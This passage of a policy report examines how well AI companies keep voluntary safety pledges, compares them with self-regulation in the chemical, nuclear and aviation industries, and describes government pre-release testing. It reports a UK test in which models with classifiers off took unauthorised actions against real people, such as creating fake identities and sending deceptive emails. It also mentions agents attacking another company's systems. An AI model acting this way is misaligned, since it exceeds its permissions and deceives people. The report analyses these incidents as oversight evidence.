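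Amazon's score for information sharing, three out of four indicators (75%), shows how the rubric works. The longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives the reasons for each score. Amazon got one point for sharing information with other companies, because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which members do so. It got another for joining a forum on safety standards, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and a third because the Frontier Model Forum circulates information about risks. It got no point for sharing information with government, because the researchers found no evidence that it did.

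Amazon earned all three of its points by belonging to two organisations. The points didn't require evidence that Amazon had ever told anyone about a particular danger. The 75% score is therefore reasonable evidence that Amazon had channels for sharing information, but it shows almost nothing about what information passed through them.

### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest (13.3%), although it had signed only five months before being scored. The average was 53.3%, which is slightly inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce images or audio and so automatically received full marks for watermarking. Without those points, the average would be about 50%.

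The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored more than two out of three. (The results section of the published paper also gives an average of 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has a zero in the text but full marks in a chart in the longer version.) For some companies the commitment made little sense, because they hardly develop models of their own.

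Companies scored lower on the more demanding indicators of information sharing. All 16 had joined a forum, since all belonged to the consortium. Nine shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that circulated information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, direct access to their models. Selling products to the government or testifying before Congress did not count. Google and Microsoft have since agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so they would probably earn the point today, raising the figure to 25%.

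Companies sometimes judged themselves more kindly than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this under public reporting, but not again under information sharing, which they took to require something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point for it. The White House had not set up a way to settle such disagreements.

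### What a zero means

A zero on this rubric often doesn't mean that a company broke a promise, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they had done. A company could guard its weights very well, keep the details secret for good reason, and score zero. Anthropic lost a point on weight security because its policy described access controls without specifically mentioning who could reach the weights, but that omission is weak evidence about who can reach them.

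The scores can also overstate compliance, because a company that describes a security programme gets the point whether or not the programme works. The scoring also favours companies that employ people to write about safety, which the largest developers can easily afford. Wang and colleagues ignored conduct that contradicted a company's promises. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

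Secrecy is a plausible reason for companies not to disclose some information, but a poor reason for withholding other information. At least one company publicly satisfied each of the indicators for weight security, so companies must be able to disclose something about it without helping thieves. When the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories directly in 2024 whether they had kept their commitments, the six that replied still offered less evidence on information sharing than on red-teaming and watermarking. Wang and colleagues, who describe Heikkilä's work, reached much the same result using only documents.

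Another way around the problem is to test the products. *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) compared company websites and technical documents with direct tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and found significant gaps between what the companies advocated and what they did. Such tests can show how a chatbot behaves, but not whether its developer warned a government about a risk or has a programme for detecting insider threats.

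Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches the company's promises to its actions, though they don't endorse every claim on it. The White House accord of September 2026 goes further in one respect, by calling for an outside auditor.

### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was unusually easy to check. After the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. Many had at least published something, and METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes at least ten of the signatories.

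According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. These are the clearest breaches in the record. The institute's reviewers still gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed safety commitments.

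The frameworks that companies published also scored poorly in one assessment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the French nonprofit SaferAI, rated 12 frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at about 35%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also noted how much the frameworks differ, but it did not grade them.

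The Seoul commitments never required frameworks to match the practice of other industries, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. The more serious finding is that many frameworks are so vague that outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed them. People can then disagree in good faith about a possible breach, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Where the raters agree

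The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than the other ratings. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they publish about their main models rather than on safety. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, according to the index's 2025 edition. Part of the drop may come from new criteria and newly included companies, so it is poor evidence that any given company became more secretive.

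| Company | Wang and colleagues (evidence to end of 2024) | Future of Life Institute (July 2026) | Transparency index (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83.3%, first of 16 | C, second of 9 | Middle group |
| Anthropic | 80.0%, second | C+, first | Middle group |
| Google | 76.7%, third | C, third (as Google DeepMind) | Middle group |
| Meta | 66.7%, joint fifth | D+, fourth | Middle group |
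| IBM | 53.3%, seventh | Not rated | 95 out of 100 |
| xAI | Did not sign | F, seventh | 14 out of 100 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the first two ratings, though even they fall well short of full marks. xAI does badly in every rating that includes it. IBM's position depends almost entirely on what is being rated. Its 95 points are for describing its models, including the data and computing power behind them, while the White House commitments covered many other things.

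Raters also disagree on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta overtook Google DeepMind in an earlier SaferAI round, in July 2025. That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put Google DeepMind third and Meta sixth, but it graded much more than frameworks. The index's 2026 edition uses SaferAI's indicators to grade frameworks, and on that part Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a C-. So the two raters differ less than it appears from the overall rankings.

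Small changes in rank or grade deserve little attention. In the December 2025 index, xAI, in fourth place, scored only 0.07 points more than Meta, in sixth. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in 2026 after losing 0.03 points. xAI's fall to seventh is more meaningful because its score dropped by almost half, from 1.17 to 0.65.

Agreement between the raters is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had independent information, because they all rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. If a company's published account were wrong, every rater might make the same mistake. The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the nine companies, and five answered, but it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little about it.

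### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that the pledges had achieved anything, since a company may promise what it already does or plans to do. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what the same companies would have done without it. No study of AI commitments has a control group to estimate this. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only once, so their figures can't show a change in behaviour.

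The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The companies the White House approached first were probably already better at what the pledge covers, and Wang and colleagues lean towards that explanation too. The pledge itself is a much less likely cause of the 24-percentage-point gap, because the July signatories had only two more months to act on it and both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring.

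Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored much higher than the other companies (74.4% against 40.7%). This is nearly the same finding, because the forum's six members are the seven July signatories without Inflection. Membership itself earns two of the 30 points, which explains only a small part of the gap. The forum's technical guidance may have helped members comply, but they are also among the largest developers of frontier models, with the most staff to write safety documents.

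A better study would score signatories and similar non-signatories before and after a pledge. If the signatories improved more, the pledge would deserve some of the credit. This would be hard now for the White House commitments, because by 2024 most of the important American developers had signed, and xAI, which hadn't, signed the Seoul commitments instead.

Pledges may be useful even if they change little at the companies that sign them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people called the commitments a good first step, partly because policymakers could see prototypes of possible rules in action. But pledges should be specific enough to learn from, and many of these were too vague.

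### Cheap promises and costly ones

If companies make promises mostly for publicity, we would expect them to keep the ones that require little or help sell products, and neglect the others. The highest and lowest White House scores fit this pattern. All 16 companies joined a forum and reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only two shared non-public information with the government, only two tested for the full list of dangers, and only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

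The best comparison is within the commitment on public reporting, which a company couldn't have kept in private. In the longer version of the study by Wang and colleagues, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations to the required standard, and only five the results of adversarial tests. A single document could have covered all three. The standard was fairly strict, however. Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results but lost the point because none dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The commitment also let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish.

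Other results fit the theory less well. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI, though a modest public education programme would be cheap and good for a company's image. Large companies can also afford to reward people who report flaws, yet the average score for that commitment was 34.4%. Good security for model weights is expensive, but it protects a company's most valuable property, so the very low scores for that commitment probably reflect secrecy more than cost. Nobody has measured what each promise costs, and after seeing the scores it is easy to assume that the neglected ones were expensive.

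The strongest support comes from pledges to pause, which could make a company lose its lead if it kept them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic (in version 3.0 of its policy), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Strictly speaking, a company that announces a weaker policy has withdrawn a promise rather than broken it, but the difference is small for anyone who was relying on the promise.

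Companies can also keep a demanding promise in a weaker form. The leading developers have outsiders test their models, as they promised the White House. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no independent review of safety evaluations, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Testing this late can still protect the public from a dangerous release, but it can't prevent harm from the model's first weeks of internal use.

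## How well has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

The US chemical industry launched its own safety and pollution scheme in 1989, and researchers have compared companies that joined with similar companies that didn't. Nobody has done the same for AI companies that made voluntary promises. There are also long records from nuclear power, air pollution control and aircraft certification. Self-regulation probably helped make nuclear plants safer, but chemical companies that joined their industry's scheme may have polluted more than they otherwise would have.

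### Chemicals: a scheme without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most people didn't distinguish between them. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada four years earlier.

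Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. But as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes covered companies' practices rather than their results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check its assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can agree to impose on each other.

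A scheme like this can attract the worst performers. Without a shared programme, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something about each company from the differences. Companies in the same programme look more alike, an effect that King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A heavy polluter gains the most from this because it is the most likely target of lawsuits, campaigns and inspections. After an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Because nobody checks, it can have this protection without spending much on pollution control. Economists call it adverse selection when the worst performers tend to join, and moral hazard when members tend to make less effort once they are protected.

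Companies also have better reasons to join. A heavy polluter may have the most to learn from other members. Large, well-known companies such as DuPont may gain so much from a better industry reputation that joining is worthwhile even if others contribute nothing.

To find out which effects were stronger, King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which all but the smallest plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

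Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved no faster than other companies. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test is weak because it relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and the number of members in the data grew only from 130 to 160.

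Over the same decade, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a typical member could truthfully have reported large reductions even if the programme had contributed nothing to them. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members. If so, it did some good, but among non-members rather than the members its designers meant it to improve.

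These results are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If the ones that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by relying on the fact that a company usually joins on behalf of all its plants. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey and joins partly for that reason. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can use differences in membership that arise this way to estimate the effect of membership itself.

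Their published estimate covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Emissions from all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of reductions.

The exact figure deserves some caution. In the earlier version, which used a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of their tests and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in several. Their method also assumes that what a company does at one plant doesn't affect its others. The estimate would make Responsible Care look better than it is if cleaner equipment spread from New Jersey to Louisiana, and worse than it is if the company moved dirty production to Louisiana. But they didn't find in either version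 that membership reduced pollution on average.

The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. The difference may be because an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and widely publicised, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, self-regulation works best on harms that also hurt the company. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, since the model's faults would have annoyed its customers.

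All these results concern the original programme. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every participant needed independent certification from 2005. King and Lenox's study seems to have contributed to the change. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that described their research as playing a direct role.

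### Nuclear power: peer inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. That December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes how bad safety practices were before the accident and how much INPO then did to improve them. The plant owners were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

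INPO demands far more of its members than Responsible Care did. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described its methods in 2011. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third of them were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the site. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, which the utilities shared according to how many reactors each owned.

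After the inspections, INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president revealed all of them to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. About 40% of the grades were 1s, and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

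The utilities also had a financial reason to care about their grades. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for sites with good ones. It also required each utility to belong to INPO or show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that could close a plant. This mattered greatly at the Peach Bottom plant, where INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems from December 1984, including employees who slept on the job. INPO sent letters, met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and scheduled more inspections, but it was still dissatisfied with the response. Its concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO later condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting the plant, and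 several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

INPO found the problem and had the expertise to recognise a bad remedy, but it needed the government to close the plant. Although INPO had good information throughout, at least three years passed between the first reports and the executives' departure. Peer pressure alone would probably have taken longer.

The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have made the nuclear industry safer. Over three decades, utilities had greatly reduced the number of automatic emergency shutdowns and cut their combined rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. But it is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company usually joins at the same time, which leaves almost no non-members to compare the members with. The chemical industry, by contrast, had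 hundreds of non-members for researchers to study.

The NRC also claimed to have improved its own oversight after Three Mile Island. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, disputed this in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), arguing that the agency favoured the industry and had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If that is right, INPO may deserve more of the credit for the improvement. It would also mean that a regulator can be a useful backstop without being very good, as long as companies believe it might close a plant.

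### Air pollution: promises under surveillance

Peach Bottom was a single plant, so it can't show how often companies keep their promises because a regulator is watching. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study when facilities that had committed to regulating themselves went on to improve their compliance with the law.

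Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators heavily monitored both them and their competitors. This fits the game between two AI companies, in which taking care becomes viable once the rival also faces a penalty for not doing so. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. So these promises seem least reliable when they come from the companies that most need to change, as the theory of adverse selection would suggest.

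More surprisingly, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. They suggest that a manager who volunteers may believe in the commitment, while one who signs under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. The result could also reflect which facilities are threatened, since regulators presumably threaten the ones that already worry them. Either way, it doesn't mean that enforcement is unnecessary. Surveillance works partly because inspectors can act on the violations they find, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

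### Aircraft: the company's own staff as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. But engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing do much of the checking, and may approve some technical data on the FAA's behalf. This gives the agency expertise that it would struggle to hire. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised the arrangement as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. Major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

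In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Much of the investigation concerned MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

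Boeing had some warning of the danger. One of its test pilots took ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, longer than the four seconds that federal guidelines assume, and judged the result catastrophic. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the investigation, no rule required Boeing to share this information with the FAA or its customers, and it didn't. In 2016 one of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA also raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the agency. Boeing did not adequately change the design.

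Delegation should have helped the FAA, because someone acting on its behalf was worried about the aircraft two years before the first crash. But those concerns reached only Boeing, not the FAA. The committee found inherent conflicts of interest in the system, which is unsurprising given that a Boeing vice president was in charge of the company's delegated certification work.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so some readers may discount its harsher language, though the investigators had about 600,000 pages of records. Two crashes of one model can't show that delegation usually fails, since air travel became much safer while the FAA was using it. But Boeing and the FAA mainly defended themselves by suggesting that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, a defence arguably as damaging as the criticism. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash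 twice in five months, the regulations needed repair.

Of the public bodies in these cases, the FAA had the clearest power to stop a dangerous product before anyone used it, but that power was of little use while the agency depended on Boeing to tell it what was wrong. People who want a similar approval system for AI models would first need to solve the problem of regulators depending on companies for this information.

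### Would the nuclear model work for frontier AI?

In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King identifies some features that effective schemes share. They use outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline members. They evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and provide a forum for revising the rules. The table compares the three industry arrangements with frontier AI in the United States.

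| | Responsible Care, before 2002 | INPO | Boeing's delegated certification | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Yes | Yes, severely | Partly | Partly |
| Who inspects? | The company itself | INPO, the NRC and insurers | Largely Boeing's own staff | Company teams, invited testers and, under the September accord, an outside auditor |
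| What does a bad performer risk? | Expulsion, in theory | Embarrassment, higher premiums, dismissals, closure | Refusal of a certificate | Bad publicity; fines under some state laws |
| Who can step in? | Government, but only to enforce the law and not the codes | The NRC | The FAA, if it knows of the problem | No federal body with a standing power to block unsafe models |

Chemical companies shared a reputation just as nuclear utilities did, so a shared reputation can't be what made INPO more successful. It does help explain why such schemes begin. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. But as King and Lenox point out, an association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people believe about pollution without reducing it.

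AI companies share a reputation to some extent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, other developers came under scrutiny too. But the companies also compete over who is safer, and a rival's accident does less harm to a company that can win staff and customers afterwards. If a pledge makes all its signatories look alike, it could weaken Amodei's race to the top. The White House accord's signatories include both Anthropic, which had the Future of Life Institute's highest grade, and xAI, which got a failing grade.

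The small number of frontier developers should make self-regulation easier. Six AI companies signed the accord, compared with INPO's 26 utilities, and a small group can more easily notice when a member isn't contributing. But according to King and Lenox, nuclear power had another advantage, because government regulation reduced competition between the utilities. An American utility could lend its engineers to inspect another's reactor without much fear of losing business, and it didn't have to worry that a Chinese utility would take its customers. If a third of the team inspecting Anthropic came from OpenAI and Google, they would see some of the most valuable trade secrets in the industry, so inspectors who don't work for a rival would suit AI better.

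How inspectors are paid also matters. The utilities all paid into a common budget for INPO, so no single utility could dismiss an inspector whose findings it disliked. Under the White House accord, an auditor that depends on one company for its fee might worry about losing the work. The six signatories could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund. They could also copy INPO's practice of notifying the regulator of serious problems at a plant. Under the accord, a serious warning could go no further than the company's board, just as one at Boeing never left the company.

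The oil industry shows the risk of having a lobbying group run such a body. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist, wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling, and the government adopted them as regulations. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. From 2004 to 2009, workers on offshore rigs died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation, though different conditions at sea might explain some of it.

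INPO was also regulating a technology that changes slowly. An inspection every two years is reasonable for a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. An inspection takes five or six weeks, about as long as Anthropic's delay to its next training run. The pace of AI development is less of an obstacle if inspectors examine the company instead of each model. INPO's teams looked at training, maintenance and how a site corrected its mistakes, and they could do much of this while the reactor was running. An AI inspectorate could examine how a company secures its model weights, monitors its agents and handles bad test results. These practices probably change more slowly than the models.

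Building the inspectorate could be harder to speed up. INPO began work in 1979 but, according to the commission, took until the Peach Bottom case in 1988 to establish its authority, and AI companies may not have that long.

A government regulator could give a new body authority sooner. When the oil spill commission was considering an INPO for drilling, its co-chair Bill Reilly wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as the Insurance Journal reported in *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission's report describes what can happen without such backing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Like AI developers, the banks understood their products better than the regulator did, but firms such as Bear Stearns still failed to foresee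 how badly a fall in house prices could hurt them. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years after it began and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The US government can put pressure on AI companies, as its June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. But those controls were a sudden intervention, whereas polluters in Short and Toffel's data were more likely to keep their promises under steady surveillance. If AI companies signed the September accord partly because they feared another such intervention, they did so in circumstances that made polluters less likely to follow through. This comparison is limited, since the companies also had commercial and safety reasons to sign.

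Measuring results may be the hardest part to copy. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nuclear utilities can count emergency shutdowns, which happen often enough to reveal a trend long before a meltdown. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent, since test results can be ambiguous and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Developers could count how often their agents exceed their permissions or try to bypass a safeguard, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt, and companies that monitored their agents more closely would report more incidents.

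## What do AI companies tell governments before they have to?

CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026. Officials can now learn a lot about many leading models before their public release. They learn much less about models a company keeps for its own use and, as far as the published arrangements show, even less about what it plans to train next.

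### Six kinds of information

A company reveals far more by describing the model it will train next year than by pointing an official to the test results already public on its website. The table lists information roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Information | What a regulator could decide with it | What the regulator would still not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published test results | Which companies need a closer look | Which results the company left out |
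| Unreleased test results | Whether to warn banks, hospitals or other likely victims | Whether the company tested competently |
| Access to the model | Whether the company's results hold up, and how easily a user can get round the safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Access with safeguards removed | How much harm a thief or a determined attacker could do, and so how strong the protections need to be | Whether anyone could steal the model |
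| Security arrangements | Whether the company can protect the weights from criminals or a foreign state, or needs help | What the company will build next |
| Internal capabilities and training plans | Whether to prepare defences, or ask for a delay, before a more capable model exists | Whether the plans will work |

Removing the safeguards lets testers find out what a model can do. If a model with safeguards refuses to write a program for hacking a bank, the tester learns that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model could have written the program. Officials need to know that too, because the safeguards might not stop someone who stole the model's weights.

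The most sensitive information isn't always the most useful. An official would learn almost nothing from training plans about whether next week's release is safe, but might learn a lot from a few days with the model. The plans are much more useful for deciding whether power companies need stronger defences by next year. A general promise to share information with the government therefore means little until the company specifies which kind.

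### GPT-5.6 and the government's testers

Outsiders can trace part of how OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a model from the summer of 2026, went from a standing agreement to a restricted release.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's announcement of three newer agreements.

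Evaluators often get more access to models than customers do. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, and some of those models were still unreleased. NIST did not disclose in either announcement how long evaluators had each model, so the total is hard to interpret. A two-day check and a month of determined attacks would both count as one evaluation.

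The best public account of what such tests can reveal comes from Britain. In July, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of a version called GPT-5.6 Sol and of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nolan reports that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off key classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol two. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the counts don't measure how dangerous the models are relative to each other.

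A company that tested only with its usual protections on might never have seen the models move from the test environment to real targets. The researchers still don't fully understand why this happened, and the institute is building tighter network controls and live monitoring. A government that asks for a model without safeguards also takes on the developer's job of containing it, and may not do it any better than the developer would.

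OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. The Trump administration had asked the company to restrict the release, according to the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the restricted period at two weeks. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

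So the government did influence this release, but it's unclear whether any test result was the reason. Officials may have reacted to something the evaluators found, or they may have been cautious about a powerful new model. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, describes a process with no published criteria or defined timelines, in which companies probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" in its May announcement, but it named no release that CAISI's findings had delayed or changed. Companies may well have fixed problems quietly after a test. Even a short public note on what the evaluators found and what the developer did about it would help outsiders judge whether the tests make models safer.

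CAISI's independence is also in some doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could bring worrying findings to senior people sooner, but it makes technical judgements harder to separate from political ones.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump created another channel when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for sharing models.

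The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means how good a model is at hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside this definition, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

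The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model qualifies while it is still under development. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, which may come before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, officials could have it from 30 January.

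The government had considered asking for more. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a May draft would have set the period at 90 days, and that an early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory.

Any access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order leaves the details to be worked out with developers. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

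Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models may "be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House ruled out using that section as the basis for a licensing system, but it kept the government's powers under other laws, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic ten days later.

### A framework that few people have read

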